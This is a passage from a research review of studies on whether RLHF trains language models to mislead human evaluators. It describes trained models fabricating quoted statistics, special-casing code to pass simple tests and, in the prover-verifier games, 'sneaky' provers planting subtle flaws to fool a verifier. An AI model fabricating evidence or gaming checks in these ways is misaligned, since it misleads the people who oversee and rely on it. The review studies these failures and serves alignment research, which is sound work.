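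The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, then dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed with everything during a training phase. Those who remained were probably more careful than typical raters. They had three minutes to judge each argument, far too little to read a 5,000-token passage. They had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They judged answers to 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which version of the model had written them, and nobody saw the same question twice.

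### What the evaluators missed

The table compares the evaluators' judgments before and after RLHF:

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Share of evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

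With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The comparison of false positive rates on QuALITY is unusually clean because it covers only two-option questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model must therefore have defended the same wrong option each time, so apart from chance and differences between evaluators, the rise has to come from its arguments. The programming comparison is less clean because two wrong programs for the same puzzle can contain different mistakes.

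The average rise in each evaluator's error rate was statistically significant in all three setups, though only just for programming, which had ten evaluators (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for both QuALITY setups). Evaluators did not put less effort into checking outputs written after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on those programs, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after RLHF.

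The published figures also make it possible to estimate which kind of mistake became more common. Approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one both raise the error rate, but the first raises approval and the second lowers it. If the share of correct answers stays constant, then as percentages of all answers

rise in wrongful approvals = (rise in error rate + rise in approval) / 2

rise in wrongful rejections = (rise in error rate − rise in approval) / 2

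For programs, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so wrongful approvals rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections barely changed. On QuALITY with the general reward, wrongful approvals rose by about 8 points and wrongful rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific reward, wrongful approvals rose by about 11 points and wrongful rejections by about 5. These estimates are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

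In terms of the approval model, the changes in the programs greatly increased approval of wrong answers and barely reduced approval of right ones. But complexity was only one of those changes, so this doesn't show that complexity caused the increase.

The study's pay scheme may have raised the false positive rates for programs. A fully confident verdict on a program earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether a program was correct could therefore average $5 by guessing with full confidence. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure", which they counted as disagreeing with the model, and caution against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. Evaluators with more reason to withhold approval might have accepted fewer incorrect programs.

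### Wrong programs that are harder to read

The two wrong programs mentioned earlier, one with a helper function and one without, were meant to solve a puzzle about a list of 1s and −1s. Each query gives a range of positions in the list, such as 1 to 3. The program must print 1 if some reordering of the list makes the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise.

The program from before RLHF sorts the list and sends each query to a helper function, "check", which adds only the first and last numbers in the stretch. For the list −1, −1, 1, 1 and positions 1 to 3, those numbers are −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so the program prints 1. That is wrong because three numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

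The post-RLHF program sorts the queries by where they end, keeps a running total of the list in its original order, and answers the queries in a nested loop. It does not account for reordering, and it updates a counter that has no effect on the output. Its cyclomatic complexity is 8, compared with 5 for the earlier program. It passed all the tests evaluators resorted to, but it passes only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests for the puzzle, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier program.

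A very small test would have shown that the later program was wrong. If the list is 1, −1 and the stretch covers both positions, the correct output is 1, but the program prints 0, as it does for every stretch that reaches the end of the list. So the evaluators were also unlucky or careless in choosing their tests.

Wen and colleagues report the same tendency across wrong programs, which had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity after RLHF. They do not describe what happened to correct programs. If those changed by as much, training made the model's code harder to read whether or not it was correct. That result would be equally compatible with strategic obfuscation and a change in coding style.

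The study probably already contains the programs needed to check this. For 200 of the 250 questions in each dataset, Wen and colleagues chose cases in which the model was right both times or wrong both times, in balanced numbers. They could calculate the difference-in-differences in complexity for these programs without any puzzle moving between the groups as a result of training.

### A reward that could not detect unreadable code

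It is also doubtful that the harder-to-read programs count as strategic obfuscation. No person judged programs during training, and the reward depended only on two tests, so a clear program and a tangled one that printed the same results earned the same reward. If training favoured tangled code, the reason could not have been that people find its mistakes harder to see.

The complexity could be a by-product of passing simple tests. In another puzzle, the program must decide whether a set of points can be divided between two parallel lines. The program written after RLHF prints "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is wrong if all three lie on one line. A special case like this can still pass a simple test, and each one adds a branch to the program. The extra branches may then confuse an evaluator, even if they were only added to pass tests.

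RLHF also changed the programs in ways that could mislead evaluators without making the code harder to read. Wen and colleagues found wrong programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first test. The programs written after RLHF also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list. Both changes make sense if training rewards programs for working on simple inputs.

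In one case, the misleading program from after RLHF is shorter than the earlier program and has fewer nested conditions. The puzzle concerns winter tires that last for k days, and the later program counts the days below freezing, divides by k and rounds up. It passed three of the evaluator's tests, including one that the earlier program had failed. Readability alone therefore can't explain why the error-detection rate for programs fell from 70.4 to 52.1 percent. Some of the fall would probably remain if someone rewrote every program as clearly as possible but kept the mistakes.

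### Arguments that persuade without being complex

Wen and colleagues describe the QuALITY arguments after RLHF as more consistent, with more convincing evidence and subtler reasoning errors. They do not describe them as longer or harder to follow. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, it defended one option throughout. That probably makes an argument easier to follow, even when the conclusion is wrong.

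One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would receive more money, both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it argued loosely about costs and subscriptions. After RLHF, it presented what looked like quotations from the passage, including claimed benefits of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues say the model fabricated this evidence. An evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics.

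The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators sometimes found it nonsensical or irrelevant. In other cases the model quoted real sentences that did not support its answer. All these arguments could be shorter and plainer without being more honest. The QuALITY results are evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing, which is broader than the claim that training favours complexity.

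### Flaws in the reading experiment

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the study. They reran its code on QuALITY with the general reward model and reproduced the simulated part of the result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B on 88.5 percent of questions.

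They looked for the cause and found that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6 percent of the training questions and 86.4 percent of the validation questions, which are set aside for checking. These figures are a model's estimates, but they are probably not far off, because GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92 percent of the time when it had the full story.

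The reward model scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself. It had no access to the story, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. On most questions, then, the model being trained couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it. Training still made the arguments sound better.

To test the setup without these flaws, Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an option, and rewrote the prompts so that a quotation counted as trustworthy only if it matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent, which is roughly chance.

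Several changes could have contributed to this large difference. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story evidently explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The critique attributes that decline entirely to the two flaws, but it disappeared with both flaws in place, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it.

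The pattern is also a limited test of whether a model misleads people. If accuracy stays near 50 percent while arguments become more persuasive, a model can mislead more people without becoming less accurate. Only human evaluators could have shown whether this happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They reran only one of the three setups, citing a tight budget. Each run with full stories used eight high-end processors for about three days. Their argument about the task-specific reward model is based on reading the code, although the missing story would be an equal problem there.

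### How an output limit could make programs dense

In the programming experiment, the model could write at most 384 tokens, and the experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions because they were too long. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the output limit may have encouraged denser programs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clearly organised solution with helper functions takes 420 tokens. The limit cuts it off before the line that prints the result, so it fails both tests and earns no reward. Defining and calling helper functions uses tokens, so the same solution without them takes only 370. It runs successfully and earns the full reward. PPO would then make programs without helper functions more common, even though nobody had tried to read either version.

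The output limit could explain the loss of helper functions, but it explains the higher cyclomatic complexity less easily, because extra branches also use tokens. Chandna and colleagues separately suggest that a model given half a puzzle might add those branches to cover whatever the missing half could require. The program about 1s and −1s fits the output-limit explanation poorly, because it has 24 lines, compared with 16 before RLHF, and wastes several tokens on the unused counter. However, one example chosen for illustration can't settle the matter, and the limit may have affected many programs that the paper does not print.

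Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these restrictions explained most of the programming result. They did not retrain the model with a higher limit, so their doubt about their own explanation is also a matter of judgment.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues responded in the version of the critique posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in December 2025. They argue that shortening inputs is common in popular training software. They say the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many others can't.

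This is a fair point about software, but it doesn't justify cutting the stories so severely. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, more than eight times the number the model received from each story. Memory and cost might have prevented the researchers from using the full 4,096. Even so, a developer who found that most questions had become unanswerable would presumably choose shorter stories.

Their defence of withholding the story from the reward model is stronger. Real raters don't have time to check every answer against a long text, so a reward model without the text could represent a hurried rater. They also point to earlier experiments on QuALITY in which judges lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The study's own evaluators had the story and could search it for a quotation. The reward model was therefore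 less able to catch invented evidence than the people it was supposed to represent.

The two sides also disagree about whether the misleading behaviour was unintended. Wen and colleagues now say they deliberately used flawed rewards to imitate flawed supervision. They maintain that the deception was still unintended, because they did not instruct the models to deceive, train them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also say that intention is a matter of degree. The researchers used a probing experiment to examine the separate question of whether the models represented their answers as wrong.

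The original paper presented its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues object that it never mentioned the shortened stories or the missing context. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table that the reward model received none of the story.

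### What the dispute leaves standing

The people in the study did approve more wrong answers after this training, and Chandna and colleagues do not challenge those judgments. A comparison run that rewarded true correctness misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than PPO itself. Chandna and colleagues question how often ordinary RLHF has the same effect. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the risk plausible for future models, but they think the flaws probably inflated the reported effects.

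The corrected run fits the approval model's prediction that a language model gains more from learning to answer correctly, when it can, than from hiding its mistakes. In the original run, the shortened stories made most questions impossible to answer, so the model could improve only its persuasion. Developers can avoid that problem by supplying the full text, but they can't avoid it so easily when a task is beyond the model's ability. The original result may be a better guide to such tasks than to reading comprehension. The corrected run doesn't test this, because its questions were answerable.

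The study's one suggestive finding about complexity is that wrong programs became harder to read and evaluators fell back on tests that the programs passed. Strategic obfuscation would produce this pattern, but so would a reward for passing simple tests or a tight limit on output. The finding is therefore weak evidence of strategic obfuscation, and nobody appears to have published a replication with human evaluators that could strengthen it.

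Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without evaluators by retraining the programming model with complete puzzle descriptions and a much higher output limit, then measuring helper functions and cyclomatic complexity in correct and incorrect programs. If the programs were still as hard to read, the original limits would no longer be a good explanation. But to test for strategic obfuscation, researchers would also need to train the model on ratings from people who read the code, because the original experiment gave no extra reward for unreadable code.

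## Do length and complexity make people miss errors?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed more errors in the programs the model wrote after RLHF, which were also harder to read. But those programs had changed in other ways too, so complexity may not have caused the misses. A better experiment would show people versions of the same wrong answer that differ in length or complexity, and count how many people notice the mistake. Few researchers have done exactly that, and most vary the length or difficulty of answers without keeping the mistake the same.

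### Short, medium and long arguments

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 pieces of reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Each piece gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the 15, the researchers changed the conclusion to the wrong answer but left the analysis intact.

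The outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues divided them into thirds by length. Their statistical model gave these estimates:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that participants rejected | 24.5% | 54.2% | 30.7% |
| Right outputs that participants accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |

Participants caught the fewest mistakes in the short outputs, the opposite of what we would expect if length simply hid mistakes. Perhaps a short analysis contains too little information to contradict a false conclusion.

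The medium-length advantage is uncertain, because each question appeared with an output of only one length. The seven wrong outputs average just over two per length group, so one conspicuous mistake among the medium outputs could account for the whole advantage. The 95 percent confidence intervals also overlap, running from 13 to 42 percent for short outputs, 36 to 71 for medium and 17 to 49 for long. The longest output had only 150 words, so the experiment can't show what happens when an answer fills several pages. Friedman and colleagues suggest a follow-up that presents the same content at different lengths, such as 50, 100 and 150 words.

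### Confused evaluators and lenient ones

Evaluators may miss more errors because they become worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, or because they become more willing to approve any answer, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these two causes.

Suppose each answer gives an evaluator some impression of wrongness. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. She flags an answer when the impression passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and right answers give her. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, then

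d′ = z(share of wrong answers flagged) − z(share of right answers flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong answers flagged) + z(share of right answers flagged)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84. A higher c means the evaluator needs a stronger impression before she flags anything.

The following invented figures show two ways in which her error-detection rate could fall:

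| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Readier to approve | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| Less able to tell | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In the second row, she tells right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before but is more willing to accept answers she is unsure about. In the third, she is as strict as before but worse at telling right from wrong. The false positive rate rises from 30 to 50 percent in the second row and only to 40 percent in the third, so the larger rise occurs where her ability has hardly changed. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two cases by the false positive rate alone. They also need to know how often evaluators flag right answers.

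The formula gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.12 for short outputs, 0.99 for medium and 0.32 for long when applied to Friedman and colleagues' estimates. The negative value means participants rejected correct short outputs slightly more often than incorrect ones. At face value, these differences reflect ability more than leniency, but they are as uncertain as the detection rates because there were few outputs. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, sensitivity fell by about half a point if evaluators flagged correct programs as often as before, as the published figures suggest. Subtler mistakes could lower sensitivity as easily as tangled code, because d′ depends on the answers as well as on the person judging them.

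### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) provide much better evidence on length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had a model answer each question, then explain its answer in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Each of 179 participants saw 40 questions, each with one version of the explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answer was the same in every version, so length was unrelated to whether it was right.

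Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with none. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

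This looks like a shift in criterion. If raters approve any answer they think is probably right, longer explanations will lead them to approve more answers, both right and wrong. Their false positive rate will rise even if they are no worse at telling the two apart. However, the participants, most of whom lacked expertise in the subjects, were barely better than chance to begin with, so the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of sensitivity. The long explanations also contained more reasoning as well as more words, so the reasoning may account for some of the added confidence.

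*Plausibility as Failure* looks more closely at people who treat length as a sign of quality. Its three evaluators, all members of the research team, judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. One complained that an answer was "too brief", although the researchers considered it clear and complete. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's LeChat wrote 386, but the researchers found that the extra words did not improve quality proportionately. The evaluators did not always object to the weak references in Gemini's long answers. In the last round, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, then speculated about the changes the charter had made, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem.

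This study did not vary length independently, and three colleagues are too few to estimate how often people make such mistakes. But the evaluators knew the purpose of the experiment and had academic training in communication technology, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain their mistakes.

### Difficult words and difficult layouts

An answer can also be complex without being long. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write either in short, simple words or in long words and technical terms. In other runs, they told the models to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked errors, with permission to look facts up, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error:

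| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |
| Cautious tone | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers marked factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in simple answers and about a quarter as often in complex ones, so difficult vocabulary doesn't seem to have hidden mistakes. An authoritative tone did hide them, since the crowdworkers marked errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers in authoritative answers, compared with more than half as often in cautious ones.

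This is evidence, though not decisive, against the second premise of the obfuscation argument, that evaluators miss more errors when an answer is complex. The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so the mistakes differed too. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, and the gap between 25.0 and 18.6 percent amounts to about four answers. Factual errors may also be the wrong kind to test, because a rater can look up a date without following the argument around it but has to follow a calculation to find a faulty step.

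Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning of that kind in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They took solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, most with a planted mistake in one step, and presented each in four formats without changing the mistake. One format was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the same steps as highlighted text, simplified computer code or a diagram of connected boxes. These three also summarized the problem, coloured the quantities and had buttons for moving through the steps. The researchers analysed results from 125 students, each of whom used one format.

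| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Presentation alone therefore changed how well people checked the same reasoning. The students also took slightly less time with the interactive formats, but the difference wasn't significant. However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90 percent, better than the average for any format, so the verdicts can't show whether the formats made students better at spotting errors or only more suspicious.

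The second column is more informative, because suspicion alone doesn't tell a student which step is wrong. But a student who had noticed a doubtful step and let it pass would also score better after becoming stricter, so it isn't conclusive. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and response times, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with ordinary text differ, and those for verdicts and wrong steps were all statistically significant.

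### People reviewing code

Programmers miss mistakes even in code that is short and simply structured. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers assessed assertions, which are statements in a program that check whether some condition holds. They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. These rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.62, which measures how well the programmers told correct assertions from incorrect ones, and show a bias towards approval.

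Complexity may still make people worse at spotting errors. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the change to a person or an AI. Developers accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex, while the label had no clear effect. This is the most direct evidence from software for the second premise. To separate sensitivity from criterion, we would also need to know whether complexity made developers accept correct changes more often. If they accepted correct changes at the same rate, sensitivity fell.

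The label's lack of effect seems at odds with what reviewers say, which is that they are stricter with AI-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9 percent said they would block an AI-written change if some uncertainty remained, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one. If reviewers applied that rule consistently, writing obscure code would be a poor way to win approval. But in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) found that labelling code as AI-written only partly changed how people reviewed it. All the code was in fact human-written. Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer when it was more complex, but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure how many faults reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra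 time helped.

At work, reviewers may also miss errors because there is too much code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-written code has led developers to review less deeply or focus on high-level concerns. If reviewers catch fewer errors after a company adopts AI tools, the cause could therefore be the amount of code, even if each change is easy to read.

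It is also uncertain whether more errors get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers followed a change with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often when the change was labelled as AI-written. But they also added new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests they were simply busier. A direct comparison of the two increases put the difference at 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper calls this result only suggestive, because it could not link a fix to the code that needed it.

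### What each explanation predicts

The obfuscation view requires complexity to lower the error-detection rate, but it doesn't say whether sensitivity or the criterion should change. The difference matters for training. Using the invented rates from the signal detection example, raters would approve these percentages of all answers:

| Share of answers that are wrong | At first | Readier to approve | Less able to tell |
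|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60.0 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| 10% | 75.0 | 86.9 | 68.8 |

Training on ratings would strongly favour a style that makes raters more willing to approve. A style that only confuses them would lower approval in both rows. As in the earlier approval model, confusion raises approval only when enough answers are wrong, which at these rates means more than about 44 percent. Training is therefore more likely to produce persuasive answers than confusing ones, unless the language model is wrong very often or can confine the confusion to its wrong answers.

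Wordiness that wins raters' approval could still be incidental. When 10 percent of answers are wrong, judging more leniently raises raters' approval by 11.9 points, of which 9.9 come from right answers. Training would therefore favour the wordy style almost as strongly even if raters caught as many errors as before. Steyvers and colleagues found that length raised people's confidence without measurably changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. This result supports incidental verbosity at least as well as strategic obfuscation.

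If complex answers carry complex information, sensitivity should hold steady or rise among readers who can use the detail.

### Rewriting the same mistake plainly

To find out whether complexity causes the misses, researchers can rewrite a wrong answer in plain language, keep the mistake, and measure whether more people catch it. The dense answer about the shirt would become the short, plain one. The editor must not add that the tax applies to the full price, because the original never said so and the addition would point to the mistake. A second person should confirm that the error is unchanged. For programs, researchers can automate much of this check by running both versions on a large set of tests, including the ones the original fails, and confirming that the results match.

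Researchers should rewrite correct answers in the same way as incorrect ones, or they can't measure how well evaluators tell the two apart. They also need a control version that rewords the answer without simplifying it, in case editing itself affects the verdict. Each evaluator should see only one randomly chosen version of an answer, with the same time limit for all versions.

Suppose evaluators caught 70 percent of the errors in a model's answers before training and 50 percent afterward, and rewriting the later answers plainly raises the figure to 62. Presentation would then account for 12 of the 20 lost points. The other 8 would come from something else, such as subtler mistakes or invented evidence. If evaluators flag no more right answers than they did before the rewriting, they have regained some of their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. If they flag many more, the rewriting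 may only have made them stricter, perhaps because plain prose sounds less authoritative. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 62 percent would require about 270 judgements of wrong answers for each version, and more if each person judges several. Friedman and colleagues had 168 such judgements across all three lengths.

A full recovery would show that complexity made people miss errors, but not that training selected it for that reason. For example, the model's solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study became harder to check even though no human rater took part in the training.

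The opposite result would be equally inconclusive about training. Careful evaluators with ten minutes might catch a mistake in both the plain and complex versions, while the raters whose judgements shaped the model might have had only one minute and caught it only in the plain version. The test therefore needs people working under the same conditions as the original raters. Even then, it can show only that complexity could have earned reward by hiding errors.

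## Does complexity change when the checker changes?

To find out whether a model learned to write complex answers because raters missed the mistakes in them, researchers have to change who or what checks the answers during training. Suppose they train one copy of a model on ratings from hurried shoppers and another on ratings from tax accountants, and keep everything else the same. If dense answers like the one about the shirt earn reward only because shoppers miss the mistake, the copy trained on the accountants' ratings should stop writing them, but incidental verbosity should change little.

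Such an experiment is better evidence than a correlation because both copies train on the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain a difference between them. But the checker has to change during training, because giving people more time to test a finished model shows how many mistakes they can catch, not why the model writes as it does.

### Rewarding correct answers instead of convincing ones

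Wen and colleagues changed the checker in a side experiment. The model earned a reward for a program only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, instead of the two simplest. On QuALITY, the model earned a reward only for choosing the right option. Evaluators then judged answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness improved, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. Evaluators of the programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. These results support the earlier conclusion that the models learned to mislead because of the weak rewards rather than PPO itself.

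However, the QuALITY half is a poor control. The new reward did not depend on the argument, so training did not push the model to argue well, and its arguments were generally unconvincing. Evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as disagreement. An unsure evaluator has not found a mistake, so the lower false positive rate does not mean that mistakes became easier to see.

The programming half is a cleaner comparison because the two rewards differ only in how many tests a program must pass. Wen and colleagues report approval, false positives and confidence for this run, but not helper functions or cyclomatic complexity, which would help settle the dispute over their main result. The limit on output length that Chandna and colleagues criticised presumably applied to both runs, so it would be a likely cause if programs lost their helper functions in both. If they lost them only when passing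 two tests was enough, the weak reward would be a likely cause.

The sample is also small. If half of the 160 answers were wrong and one person judged each, a false positive rate of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

### Harder to check with nobody to mislead

As described earlier, Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder to check. OpenAI, where they did the work, reports in its summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. Legibility declined most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

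This training had no rater to mislead, but if the researchers had used human ratings and seen the same decline, they might well have blamed the raters.

The obfuscation view predicts complexity where it stops the training evaluator from finding errors. This is narrower than predicting bad prose wherever nobody checks the prose, though the two are easy to confuse. Kirchner and colleagues' grader ignored the reasoning, so the model gained nothing by making it clear or by using it to fool the grader. A study of human ratings therefore needs the comparison proposed earlier, with a copy of the model trained only for correctness.

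### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to restore clarity by changing the checker. They adapted an idea that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021, the prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and a weaker one judges them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the prover had used roughly a thousand times as much computing power in its initial training. Each round has three steps:

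1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
2. The prover practises on a separate set of problems, with a prompt that assigns it a role at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples. They then start again from the original models, so the tricks that worked in one round are less likely to work in the next.

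The reward depends on V′, a solution's verifier score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the problem in that role, itself included:

reward = V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role

reward = −1 if V′ is zero or negative

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average receives a reward of 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky one. A correct but unconvincing solution receives −1 in either role, so the prover has to make its reasoning easy for the verifier to accept.

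Kirchner and colleagues tested whether this also helped people by giving solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgements. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on, and by the end they judged those solutions as well as they had judged the original model's.

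The gain in clarity came with a smaller gain in accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correctness alone. On this evidence, changing the checker can change how clearly a model writes, even when no person rates the solutions during training.

The sneaky solutions are more informative about obfuscation. In one from early in training, the prover had to work out how many glasses of lemonade a seller had left. It discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives at length, and the verifier gave the solution a high score. In one from a later round, the prover had to find the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. The solution was orderly, but it gave 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so arrived at four gallons instead of three.

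Kirchner and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, but found the same trend when GPT-4 rated small portions of many sneaky solutions. The average portion became sounder over the rounds, while the worst stayed bad. Rambling apparently stopped working once the verifier had seen enough of it, and the prover turned to small mistakes in otherwise sound solutions. This is close to what the obfuscation view predicts, but a major caveat is that a prompt had told the prover to include a subtle flaw. The result also suggests that a better checker can lead to wrong answers that are more plainly written but whose mistakes are no easier to find. In a pilot study, people's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. Fatigue may have contributed, because the same ten people judged the rounds in order over a month.

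### When a better checker does not help

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size and found that a stronger checker does not always reduce complexity. Training went much the same way with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable. In one solution to a problem about a man's age, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful notations" and finally gave the answer as 385 dollars.

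Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Another possibility is that a strong verifier can follow solutions that people can't, so training puts less pressure on the prover to produce solutions people can read.

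The version of the game closest to ordinary RLHF gave weaker results. In it, the prover had no assigned role and earned whatever score the verifier gave, whether its solution was right or wrong. The verifier still learned from its mistakes between rounds and became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. This comparison also comes from the pilot, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a difference. It leaves open whether improving the checker is enough, or whether the gains in clarity came from penalising the helpful prover for solutions that were convincing but wrong.

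These experiments also test a verifier only against the attacks the researchers tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false approvals for every prover strategy from those that limit the average error over a set of tasks. Error-detection rates are averages, so an evaluator who catches 90 percent of a model's mistakes before training may catch far fewer once training has favoured the mistakes she tends to miss.

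### Separating the solution from the explanation

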